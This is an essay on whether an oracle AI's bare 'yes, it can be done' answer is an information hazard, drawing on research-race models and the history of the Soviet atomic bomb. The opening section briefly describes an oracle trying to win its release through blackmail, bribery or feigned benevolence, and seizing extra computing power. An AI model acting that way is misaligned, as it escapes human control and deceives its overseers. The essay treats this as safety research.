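# Feasibility answers as a hazard: what an oracle gives away by saying that something can be done

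## What a bare "yes, it can be done" tells a rival

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer people's questions, so it affects the world only through the people who read its answers. *Oracle AI*, an entry by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, traces the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Researchers proposed oracles as a way to get some use out of an AI system they could not fully trust. A system far more capable than any human, and free to act, could steer events by goals its designers had got wrong, and giving it the right goals has proved harder than people expected. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the narrower option of a system that only answers. It finds considerable difficulties even there, but cautiously concludes that such a system would probably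 be safer than one free to act. Not everyone accepts this. According to a summary by pedrochaves and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a machine that picks correct beliefs out of many incorrect ones already has a goal, and that seizing more computing power would serve that goal.

An oracle that writes at length might also persuade or pressure people into releasing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, mention blackmail, bribery and feigned benevolence among the means it could try. One remedy is a restricted-output oracle, which may give only very short answers. In the most extreme version they describe, it answers a single question with yes or no. They call the design safe in the sense that they think either word is highly unlikely to get the machine released. This sense of safety doesn't cover harm the answer might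 do once other people hear it.

Suppose the oracle is honest, securely confined and right. A government asks it whether some new weapon can be built, and it says yes. A rival government learns this through a leak, or works it out from what the first government does next. The rival may then start its own programme, continue one it was about to close, or double the budget of an existing one. People who worry about this usually cite the Soviet Union's expansion of its atomic bomb programme straight after Hiroshima.

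### Feasibility, cost and method

An answer about a technology can reveal that it is feasible, roughly how much money and how many people and years it would take, and how to do it. A bare yes reveals only that it is feasible. Blueprints, measurements and recipes disclose the method, and a restricted-output oracle's answers are too limited to contain them.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) counts the feasibility of atomic weapons among the most important secrets of the war, although it was "just a single bit of information". He argues that it mattered because governments were reluctant to commit without knowing the order of magnitude of the resources they would need, or whether the work would take years or decades. But those are mostly doubts about cost and time. Hiroshima settled them by showing that one country had built the bomb during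 one war, which put an upper limit on both. An oracle that had answered "yes" in 1940 to the question "is a fission bomb possible?" would have set no such limit. A weapon that costs thirty times a country's national income is still feasible in the oracle's sense, but no rival need worry about it. A working example is therefore stronger evidence than a bare yes, and the history of the bomb may lead us to overestimate what an oracle's word alone would do.

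It is also possible to underestimate what a yes reveals, since it confirms whatever the questioner put into the question. A yes to "Can it be built in five years for ten billion dollars?" gives a cost estimate, and a yes to a narrow enough technical question can reveal part of the method. Soviet physicists had written off nuclear reactors fuelled with natural uranium because they had only considered a uniform mixture of the uranium with the material that slows the neutrons down. When espionage in 1943 showed that the Americans and British were working on such reactors, the Soviet physicists found the efficient lattice arrangement almost immediately, according to Ord.

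In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that such a thing is possible can make it likelier that someone else will succeed in replicating it. This comes closest to the bare yes, which conveys less than an idea does, because the rival already has the idea and lacks only the assurance that it will work. Bostrom catalogues harms and expressly leaves aside how common or serious they are, so his paper is not evidence that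 the danger is large.

### Wiener's codebreaker

The boldest version of the claim is much older and comes from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He worked on anti-aircraft fire during the Second World War and refused military research after it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) attacks the belief that a country can store scientific secrets the way it stores rifles. He applies the argument to the atomic bomb in chapter VII of the revised edition of 1954.

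Wiener begins with ciphers. A codebreaker ordinarily needs enough text for its patterns to repeat. But the most important thing a codebreaker can know, he writes, is that the message is not gibberish, which is why people who want to frustrate codebreakers mix meaningless strings of characters in with the real traffic. He sees science as codebreaking too, with the laws of nature as the cipher. No security service can lock that cipher away, because a foreign laboratory can study nature directly and ignore the guarded documents. Secrecy can hide only whether there is anything to find. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer changes his whole attitude to it, and is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

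Wiener concluded that the one secret about the atomic bomb the United States might have kept was that it could be built, and that the Americans gave this away to every potential enemy without hesitation. Because talent and laboratories are so widely spread, he expected others to build one more or less independently in a few years. He scorned the American faith in "know-how" as a national possession.

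Wiener did not measure the fifty per cent or say whether it is a share of the time, the money or the difficulty. He offers no case in which two groups attacked the same problem and only one knew it could be solved. His closest evidence is a story from his own war work. The same type of integral equation, which he had helped to solve, came up in three military projects that secrecy kept apart. It took the equivalent of three independent discoveries to make the results available in all three, with a delay of six months to a year and probably more. The story supports his premise that able people will find the same things separately, but not the figure of fifty per cent. If anything, it counts against his claim about know-how, since a copy of the solution would have saved those months.

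The comparison with codebreaking also fits the bomb rather badly, because a codebreaker who has the key can read the message with little effort, whereas the United States still had to build enormous factories after its physicists understood the bomb. Ord puts all the scientific work, theoretical and practical, at only 8% of the cost of the Manhattan Project (the American programme in its last three years), while about two thirds went into constructing facilities. He warns that money understates the difficulty of the science, because first-rate physicists were scarce at any price. Even so, a rival that had done half the physics would still have well over half the work of building a weapon left to do.

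Talented scientists also didn't always get past obstacles on their own. British and German teams both mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, and both rejected it. The Americans eventually told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never discovered theirs. A German physicist who heard in 1942 that a bomb was certainly possible still wouldn't have known which measurement to repeat, though he would have had more reason to look for an error.

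It is also doubtful that the United States could have kept the secret. According to an account in the University of Chicago Magazine, some of the bomb project's scientists had suggested before Wiener wrote that if nobody ever dropped the bomb, even as an experiment, other countries might assume the project had failed and not try it themselves. Their opponents replied that the secret would get out, that the government had to account for two billion dollars, that further funds would need public support, and that holding the bomb back might lead to many American deaths. An adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may also infer that the hidden thing is valuable, as Bostrom points out. Soviet scientists drew roughly that inference when the names of prominent American physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals.

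### Four ways a yes could speed a rival up

Wiener's remark about a changed attitude runs together several effects, and they need not all be present in the same case.

A yes may justify starting a project. Ord compares a government considering a bomb programme to a bidder in an all-pay auction, where everybody pays what they bid and only the winner gets the prize. Money spent on a weapon that proves impossible, or too expensive to finish, is lost. A yes removes the risk of losing it all because the weapon is impossible. It should matter most to a rival that took the idea seriously but held back out of doubt, and hardly at all to one that never doubted.

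It may also stop people from giving up. After three years of failure, a team has trouble telling a hard problem from an impossible one. During the war, for example, American, British and Soviet teams all abandoned the gas centrifuge, which separates uranium isotopes by spinning them. Small groups in the United States and the Soviet Union later got it working with fairly minor innovations drawn from existing engineering, and it became about fifty times as efficient as the alternatives. According to Ord, the American and Soviet wartime teams failed because they committed too early to a basic design and then only tinkered with it. If someone had assured them that a working centrifuge was possible, they would have had reason to doubt their design rather than the principle, but this is conjecture because nobody could give them that assurance.

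A yes may also bring people and money to an existing programme, which can otherwise stay small for years while officials wonder whether it deserves more. By Ord's figures, the American programme spent about $15 million in its three years of minor commitment and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Yet no existence proof prompted that increase, which followed a British theoretical report. The head of the American committee had filed the report away without his scientists reading it, but two physicists, Mark Oliphant and Ernest Lawrence, argued its case in Washington. A yes adds little where ordinary scientific argument has already persuaded a government.

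The last effect is fear of falling behind, which a rival can feel whether or not it doubted that the weapon was feasible. A rival that learns of the oracle's answer also learns that somebody asked, and people seldom ask about weapons that do not interest them. Fear that Germany alone would have the bomb was a key motive for both the British and the American programmes, though neither government had proof that anyone could make one. If fear is the main reason rivals start programmes, hiding the answer achieves very little when the question leaks out.

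### Telling a yes from copied know-how

All four effects shorten the lead time, which is the interval between the first achievement of a capability and a rival's. Stealing the method or reading it in print also shortens it. A short lead time therefore doesn't show by itself which of these causes was responsible, and a historian has to look at how the rival spent the interval.

| What sped the rival up | What one would expect to find |
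|---|---|
| The yes justified starting | No serious programme before the news, a decision soon after it, and officials who cite the news as their reason |
| The yes prevented giving up | A failing or shelved project that people continue or revive without any new technical information |
| The yes drew in people and money | A jump in staff and budget while the technical plan stays the same |
| Fear of falling behind | A similar jump among officials who already believed the thing feasible, and a weaker one when the news concerns a friendly country |
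| Copied know-how | Technical steps that take less time than they took the first builder, and the same design down to its arbitrary choices and mistakes |

The best comparison would cover several rivals who hear the same news when only some of them have spies. Countries without spies should gain nothing if copying explains the speed, but if knowing that it can be done explains it, every country that had been unsure should gain, with or without spies.

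Clean historical cases for this comparison are rare, because news that something can be done tends to arrive with details of how to do it. Within a week of Hiroshima, the American government published a technical report on the project that dealt with isotope separation, reactors and the making of plutonium. A country that sped up its own bomb project later in 1945 therefore knew that a bomb was possible and knew a good part of the method. The end of the war had also freed its scientists and factories for other work. Even a rival with no spies and an original design may have gained nothing from the news, since a government that already believed in the bomb and was already building one would look the same.

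## Models of how one answer changes a rival's decision

Simple arithmetic shows which governments would change their decision after hearing a yes, and economists who study research races have worked out some of what happens when several rivals compete. The figures in the examples below are illustrative, with costs and benefits in the same arbitrary unit.

### The commitment threshold

Suppose a rival values some capability at V = 100 and would have to spend C = 30 on a full effort to get it. If the capability is feasible, the effort succeeds with probability q = 0.8. If it is infeasible, the rival loses its 30 and gets nothing. Write p for the rival's prior, which is the probability it gives to feasibility before it hears any answer. Its expected gain from going ahead is then

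p × q × V − C = 80p − 30

This is positive only if p is greater than C/(qV), which here is 30/80 = 0.375. That figure is the rival's commitment threshold, the probability of feasibility above which a full effort is worth the cost.

A rival with a prior of 0.2 expects to lose 14 by trying, so it stays out. If it learns for certain that the thing is feasible, its expected gain rises to 50 and it goes in. A rival with a prior of 0.9 already expects to gain 42, so it goes in with or without the answer, though the answer raises its expected gain to 50 too.

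The threshold depends on the stakes as much as on the physics. If the effort cost only 5, the threshold would be about 0.06, and the rival at 0.2 would have started before anybody consulted an oracle. If the effort cost 90, no answer could make it worthwhile, because even a certain yes would leave an expected loss of 10. A government that fears its enemy will get the weapon first may value having it at 200 instead of 100. Its threshold then drops to about 0.19, so the rival at 0.2 would go ahead while still thinking that the weapon is probably impossible. This is roughly how the British and American governments could start work on the atomic bomb without proof that it was possible.

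The same figures can be used to calculate how much the rival would pay to ask the oracle itself. At a prior of 0.2, the rival has a one in five chance of a yes worth 50, so asking is worth 10. At a prior of 0.9, asking is worth only 3, because the rival gains only from the one in ten chance of a no, which would save it from wasting 30. Asking is worth most, almost 19, when the prior is exactly at the threshold. A leaked yes helps a rival that would otherwise not have tried, but a leaked no also helps one that would have, so an owner who guards only the yeses may still save a competitor a good deal of money.

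### Why "a single bit" misleads

In information theory, the amount of information in a message depends on how surprising it is to the recipient. A message that the recipient thought had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Ord calls the feasibility of the bomb a single bit of information, which is right about the length of the message, but a yes that is certain to be correct carries one bit of information only to someone who thought the odds were even. It carries 2.3 bits to the rival who put the probability of feasibility at 0.2, 0.15 bits to the rival who put it at 0.9, and 6.6 bits to someone who put it at 0.01.

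An oracle that can only answer yes or no gives any hearer at most one bit of information on average. This makes it hard to send a blueprint, but it doesn't limit how much a particular yes can change a rival's decision.

A correct count of bits doesn't predict what the rival will do either. With the threshold at 0.375, a rival whose prior was 0.36 receives about 1.5 bits and launches a full programme, while one whose prior was 0.39 receives about 1.4 bits and changes nothing. To predict the effect of an answer, the oracle's owner needs to know the rival's costs, how much it wants the thing, and what it believed beforehand. The owner will usually have to guess at all three.

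### An answer that may be wrong

So far the rival has taken the yes as certain. Suppose instead that the oracle is right with probability r, whichever way the truth lies. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, describe two firms racing for an innovation that may be infeasible, and they give each firm a private signal of exactly this kind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of feasibility after a yes:

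rp / (rp + (1 − r)(1 − p))

With r = 0.95 and a prior of 0.2, this is 0.19/0.23, or about 0.83. In odds, a prior of 0.2 is 1 to 4. An oracle that is right 95% of the time is 19 times as likely to say yes to a feasible thing as to an infeasible one, so a yes raises the odds to 19 to 4.

The rival's expected gain is now 36 instead of 50, which is still more than enough for it to go in. A much less accurate oracle would lead to the same decision, since it needs to be right only about 71% of the time to lift this rival's belief from 0.2 to its threshold of 0.375. An owner who hoped to protect the answer by adding noise would have to make it wrong more than about 29% of the time. The rival also doesn't need to hear the answer directly. If a rumour reports the oracle's answer correctly four times out of five, the rival's belief still rises to about 0.46, and it still goes in.

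A yes is less likely to change the decision of a very sceptical rival. If the rival's prior is 0.01, a yes from the 95% oracle should raise its belief only to 0.16, so it stays out. With a prior that low, most yeses are mistakes.

An oracle may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If it says yes to 95% of the things that are feasible, but also to 60% of the things that aren't, a yes raises the rival's estimate of feasibility only from 0.2 to 0.28, and the rival stays out again. Knowing how often the oracle says yes to feasible things is therefore of little use without knowing how often it says yes to impossible ones. And since a rival acts on the reliability it believes the oracle has, a yes from an oracle with an exaggerated reputation could lead it to start a programme that the evidence doesn't justify.

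### Paying without knowing the price

The rival in these examples knows what a full effort costs, but governments considering the atomic bomb did not. In Ord's version of the all-pay auction, a government can lose what it spent without being outbid, if the weapon turns out to cost more.

Such a government learns from a bare yes that some level of effort is large enough, but not which level. Suppose the rival is already certain that the weapon is feasible, but thinks it equally likely that the necessary effort is 30, 300 or 3,000. The weapon is worth only 100 to it, so the only effort it will consider is 30. That has a one in three chance of being large enough, and even a large enough effort succeeds only 80% of the time. The overall chance of success is about 0.27 and the expected gain is about −3, so the rival stays out. Its commitment threshold in the formula has risen to 1.125. A probability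 can't exceed 1, so no answer about feasibility alone could bring this rival in.

If another country then builds the weapon and it becomes obvious that the effort cost about 30, the chance of success returns to 0.8, the expected gain returns to +50, and the rival starts work. A yes to "Can it be done for 30?" would have had the same effect.

### When to give up

Ord also compares the government's position to a war of attrition, a contest in which everybody pays for as long as they stay in. This fits a research project better than a single payment does, because a government usually funds research year by year and can stop.

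*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) gives a clear version of economists' standard model for this. The goal is either feasible or not, and nobody knows which. A running project has a constant chance per year of succeeding if the goal is feasible, and no chance if it isn't. A long run of failure is more likely when the goal is impossible, so belief in feasibility falls for as long as nothing works.

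In this example, the prior probability that the goal is feasible is 0.5, the prize is 100 and the running cost is 5 a year. Projects with a feasible goal succeed at a constant rate of 0.25 a year, which means a little over 22% succeed within any given year. After t years without success, the odds of feasibility have fallen from 1 to e^(−0.25t), so the probability of feasibility is 0.38 after two years and 0.27 after four.

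The project is worth continuing while the expected return on a little more work exceeds its cost. At belief b the expected return is b × 0.25 × 100 = 25b a year, and the cost is 5 a year, so the project should stop when b falls to 0.2. Halac and colleagues derive the same threshold in general form, as the running cost divided by the product of the success rate and the prize. Continuing below that belief in the hope of better news is pointless, because the only good news in the model is success.

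Belief falls to 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, after about 5.5 years. By then, a project with a feasible goal has had a 75% chance of succeeding. So in one feasible case out of four, a sensible rival gives up on a goal it could have reached.

A yes that is certain to be true removes this stopping point. The return on another year's work goes back up to 25, five times the cost, and stays there however long the failures continue. The success rate is still 0.25 a year, so in the three cases out of four in which the rival would have succeeded anyway, it succeeds on the same day as before. In the fourth, it keeps going and succeeds, on average, four years after it would have quit. The yes helps only by keeping the rival from giving up. Wiener believed that knowing an answer exists takes a scientist halfway to it, which would require a higher success rate or a shorter job, and in this model the yes changes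 neither.

Copied know-how works differently. Suppose a stolen design doubles the rival's success rate to 0.5 and the rival learns nothing else. It now quits when its belief that the goal is feasible falls to 0.1, instead of 0.2. But that belief falls faster, so the rival quits after about 4.4 years. It misses 11% of feasible goals instead of 25%, and its successes come sooner.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption of a constant success rate. Another five years with the same poor design might have achieved nothing for the wartime centrifuge teams, and a yes that led them to rethink it would also have raised their success rate. People can also persist because they don't know how hard the job is. Ord suggests that the Americans might have abandoned the plutonium bomb if they had foreseen early on that it would need implosion, an extremely difficult method of squeezing the plutonium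 together with explosives.

Real projects also shrink before they close. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms can vary how much they spend, and as time passes without success they grow pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race. A yes from the oracle during this decline could lead a firm to restore funding to a project that nobody had yet proposed to close.

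### Learning from what other rivals do

Even without an oracle, rivals can learn about feasibility from each other, because a visible failure is evidence against it. Awaya and Krishna point out that when two firms work openly, belief in feasibility falls twice as fast as it does with one. With the figures above, two such projects would both stop after about 2.8 years, and between them they would miss a feasible goal 25% of the time, exactly as often as one project working alone. If they worked in secret, and each wanted the prize just as much whether or not the other had it, each would continue for the full 5.5 years, and both would miss a feasible goal only about 6% of the time.

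Halac and colleagues reach a related result for prize contests. An organiser who wants an innovation can sometimes make it more likely by hiding the contestants' results from each other until the end, so that the others' failures don't discourage anybody. This works only if everybody who succeeds shares the prize. If the first to succeed takes everything, secrecy backfires, because each contestant worries that somebody has already won. Weapons seem closer to the shared prize, since a bomb is still valuable to a country that isn't the first to build one. If so, secrecy among rival programmes already keeps some of them going, and a leaked yes would add less encouragement than it would if they could see each other fail.

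A rival's success can both discourage and encourage a firm. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, considers a firm that sees a competitor complete an intermediate stage of a project. The competitor is now ahead, so the firm is less likely to win. But the project may also be easier than the firm had feared, a reaction Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" Earlier models included only the discouragement. In Choi's model, the firm that has fallen behind may speed up or slow down, depending on which effect is larger.

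The threshold model gives a rough idea of when news of a rival's success encourages others to start and when it deters them. Suppose another country has finished the weapon, and coming second is worth less than the original 100. The doubter at 0.2 is now certain that the weapon is feasible, and starts a programme if second place is worth more than 37.5. A confident rival at 0.9 that was about to start makes the same calculation, and calls off its programme if second place is worth less than that.

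An oracle's yes comes before anyone has won, so it carries the encouraging half of the news in Choi's model and little of the discouraging half, at least until the questioner starts building. In this respect, the answer could encourage a rival more than a finished weapon would, even though it is weaker evidence about cost. The difference may be small for weapons, because a government may want one even more after its enemy acquires one.

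Awaya and Krishna model two firms that are identical except that one has a more accurate signal about feasibility. Each firm sees immediately when the other quits, and quitting is final. In the equilibrium they describe, the better-informed firm is never more likely to win than its rival and is often less likely to. When its signal is bad, it leaves early, since what it could learn from a poorly informed rival isn't worth waiting for. The rival takes this exit into account but may reasonably carry on if its own signal was good, and sometimes it succeeds. When the gap in information is large, this is the only equilibrium. Each firm would still like to have better information than it has.

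If the better-informed firm's signal is perfect, the two firms earn exactly the same, because the ignorant firm can watch whether the other one stays in. A government that owns a flawless oracle and acts on its answers in public is in a similar position, since its rivals benefit from the answers without spying. The result depends on the rivals being able to see what the government does. Awaya and Krishna justify that assumption with the example of drug companies, which have to register their trials. When they change the model so that neither firm can see the other quit, the better-informed firm earns more. Weapons programmes probably lie between these two cases, and much depends on how well the owner can hide the opening of a new laboratory or the closing of an old one.

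### Does more information make a race more dangerous?

One harm is that a rival starts or speeds up, and another is that everyone in the race becomes careless. Two well-known models of this carelessness give partly conflicting results on whether information makes it worse.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI system, though they say the model applies to other technologies. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0,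 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everybody's. The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everybody knows everything |
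|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Total ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or just make its own victory more dangerous. With private knowledge, the danger comes from weak teams that cut corners because they expect to be behind, while with public knowledge it comes from close races, where the leader could lose by being careful.

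The paper's abstract states without qualification that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The paper's formulas don't always support the claim about knowing each other's capabilities. In the last row of the table, where enmity is fairly low and skill counts for less, publishing every team's capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper.

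*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the exception much larger. It keeps most of the earlier set-up, but has two states instead of several teams and drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in this model a lead only improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. At infinity, the state in front always wins, as in the earlier model.

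They agree that total ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, but disagree about the effect of making that knowledge public. Publishing both states' capabilities can reveal that the two are far apart, which lets the leader relax and gives the laggard little reason to gamble. It can also reveal that they are nearly equal, which tempts both to cut corners. But cutting corners is worthwhile only if it improves the chance of winning, and it does so very little when luck matters a great deal. So public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the two are equally risky at a decisiveness of about 6. Openness also adds little risk in that example. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49.5% for the same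 values whether or not the capabilities are public.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks, reaches a similar result for wide gaps. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The result that applies to a real technology depends largely on how decisive that technology is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is difficult to quantify and suggest inferring it from how confident the participants sound.

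A more basic difficulty in applying either model to an oracle is that the information in both is about who is ahead. No competitor doubts that the technology is feasible, and one of them always wins the race and gets to try it. An oracle's bare yes can therefore enter the models only indirectly.

A feasibility answer can affect the race most directly by changing the number of competitors. If a yes leads a hesitant third team to join the two in the first row of the table, the risks rise to those in the second row, from 0% to 33% if the teams know nothing and from 42% to 53% if they know everything. That is a bigger change than the one between private and public knowledge in either row. Extra teams don't always add to the danger. When capability matters enough and each team knows only its own, a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. Still, for an oracle, whether its answer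 creates another rival may matter more than how much rivals should know about one another's progress.

An answer could also teach teams about their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues admit that a team ignorant of its own capability sounds strange, but they thought AI research at the time was close to that condition, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A bare yes reveals little about difficulty, but an oracle that told teams how hard the problem was would move them towards private knowledge. In both models, this can't make the race safer and may make it more dangerous.

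Finally, an answer might make the race more decisive by replacing a vague search with a clear task in which extra effort reliably brings the goal nearer. Emery-Xu and colleagues think something like this happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the Americans spent heavily on the project. They later went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. The example is weaker than it looks, because the United States had entered the war in the meantime, which would have hurried the project along anyway, and because the scientists' calculations had made ignition look improbable before the test.

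The other historical cases have a similar problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, and they decided after the fact which gaps were large, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The case with a large gap and private knowledge is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a huge arsenal without showing it. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

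Their public case with a small gap is the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but he gave it priority after the launch, and the United States put up its own satellite less than four months later. Each government already knew that the other was working on a satellite, and the Americans were building one themselves, so they learned from the launch that they were behind, not that a satellite was possible.

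## The atomic bomb: what news of Hiroshima changed in the Soviet Union and elsewhere

Before Hiroshima, the Soviet atomic bomb programme was little more than a small uranium laboratory. Two weeks afterwards, Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority, and on 29 August 1949 Soviet scientists tested one, years earlier than most Americans had expected. Ord attributes the expansion to the "undeniable proof of feasibility" that Hiroshima provided. Whether he is right depends on what Stalin and his physicists already believed before the bombing on 6 August 1945, and on what else they learned in the days after it.

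Soviet secrecy hid most of this until the 1990s. The standard history is *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) by David Holloway, a historian at Stanford University who interviewed several of the physicists. Russia has declassified many more documents since then, and Holloway retold the story in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) draws on Russian publications of the 1990s. Shamberg was an economist who had worked in the Soviet system and knew some of the people involved.

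| Date | What Soviet scientists or leaders learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 to mid-1941 | Their own physicists' results, and signs of work abroad | Physicists wrote to the government, with little result |
| Autumn 1941 | A summary of Britain's MAUD report, which found a bomb feasible | Nothing |
| 1942 | More intelligence about British, American and German work | On 28 September Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible |
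| 1943 | From spies, that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for bombs | A formal project began in February under the physicist Igor Kurchatov |
| Early 1945 | A good deal about the American plutonium bomb | In May, Kurchatov and Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who ran the project, asked for about 400 more people |
| July 1945 | That an American test was close; then President Truman's hint to Stalin at the Potsdam conference | Stalin told his advisers to hurry the work up |
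| August 1945 | Hiroshima on the 6th, Nagasaki on the 9th, an American technical report on the 12th | On the 20th Stalin signed the decree for a crash programme |

### A yes that Moscow ignored

Soviet physicists took up nuclear fission as soon as they heard of its discovery in Germany. By 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, had reached the same conclusion a year earlier and sent it to the British government in a secret memorandum. Both pairs built on a paper that Peierls had published openly. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped the Soviet work before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish their calculation.

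They were ahead of general opinion. According to Shamberg, most Soviet specialists thought that the practical use of atomic energy was at least 15 to 20 years away. In July 1940 three senior members of the Academy of Sciences warned the government that Britain, the United States and Germany were working feverishly on uranium, and asked for a state reserve of it. That year a group in Kharkov also proposed a uranium weapon to the defence commissariat. Officials practically ignored the proposal, and Khariton later judged that the group's design had nothing to do with a real bomb.

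The silence of Western physicists in the journals made a few people suspicious. Ord dates this inference to 1940. In Shamberg's later dating, the physicist Georgi Flerov could find no new results on uranium fission in the American, British and German journals after the autumn of 1941, and concluded that all three countries were developing weapons. Flerov wrote to other physicists, to officials and, in the middle of 1942, to Stalin, but his letters had little effect. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific espionage for the secret police, noticed the same gap and asked his officers abroad to find out which laboratories were working on uranium. Western secrecy therefore did reveal something, but it led to more Soviet spying rather than a bomb programme.

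The MAUD report is a better test of the effect of a yes. The British government had asked the MAUD committee, a group of six physicists, to check Frisch and Peierls's argument. In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was possible and would take two or three years. A Soviet spy in London sent Moscow a summary that autumn. (Ord and Holloway identify him as John Cairncross, Shamberg as Donald Maclean.) The report was far more informative than a bare yes because it came from first-rate physicists and gave a method and a date.

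The Soviet government did not act on the reports. German armies were advancing on Moscow, and a weapon three years away could not help stop them. Holloway adds that Beria suspected a trap, because the material the British agents were sending looked too good to be true. According to Shamberg, Stalin didn't believe that anyone could make a bomb that powerful, and he thought the reports were a trick to make him waste scarce resources. In terms of the models above, Stalin and Beria thought the source so unreliable that its yes barely changed their beliefs.

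More reports arrived by other routes in 1942, including one about German work, and Stalin ordered a study. When Kurchatov, who would lead the Soviet project, first saw the British material that autumn, he judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. This was almost three years before Hiroshima. He still hesitated to take the job, because he doubted that the Soviet Union could build anything in time for the war. In April 1944 his laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists.

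### What was new in August 1945

The decree of 20 August 1945 created a committee under Beria that could give orders to any ministry, and a new agency to build mines, reactors and factories. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. Holloway estimates that about a thousand people, perhaps fewer, were working on the project early in 1945. According to official figures, over 600,000 were working on it in 1951, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

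The end of the war can't explain this by itself. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but that month Kurchatov and Beria were still planning a bigger laboratory rather than an industry, and they asked Stalin for only 400 more people, including support staff.

The news of Hiroshima brought both proof that the bomb worked and fear of it. If Stalin had thought such a weapon impossible in 1941, he had reason to find the proof impressive. The bomb was also more powerful than his spies had led him to expect. They had predicted an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT for the American test, and Ord gives about 13,000 for Hiroshima. But Stalin may have known before Hiroshima that the weapon worked. The Americans had tested one in New Mexico on 16 July, and Truman mentioned a new weapon to him at Potsdam later that month. Holloway knows of no good evidence for when Stalin understood that the test had succeeded.

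The same museum's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) describes Stalin telling his advisers in private that the Americans simply wanted to raise the price, and that Kurchatov had to hurry. Three members of the Soviet delegation similarly wrote in their memoirs that Stalin thought the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace settlement. These remarks are about bargaining power. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* makes much the same point, that the destruction of Hiroshima alerted Stalin to the bomb's strategic importance.

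Historians differ about how frightened Stalin was. In Shamberg's account, he feared blackmail and possibly a nuclear strike. Holloway thinks he expected no major war for twenty or thirty years and mainly wanted to deny the Americans any diplomatic advantage. Either motive would have been reason enough to want the bomb, even for a ruler who had never doubted the physics.

Proof that the bomb worked also influenced which design the Soviets built first, an effect that fear can't account for. Higgins interviewed Khariton, who became the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*. In the summer of 1945, Khariton and the few colleagues allowed to see the stolen American plans were arguing about what to do with them. They had their own design and were reluctant to abandon it. After the American explosions, they stopped arguing and decided to build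 first what they knew would work. In November the physicist Peter Kapitsa protested to Stalin that the American way was long and expensive and that Soviet scientists should look for their own, and he was soon off the project.

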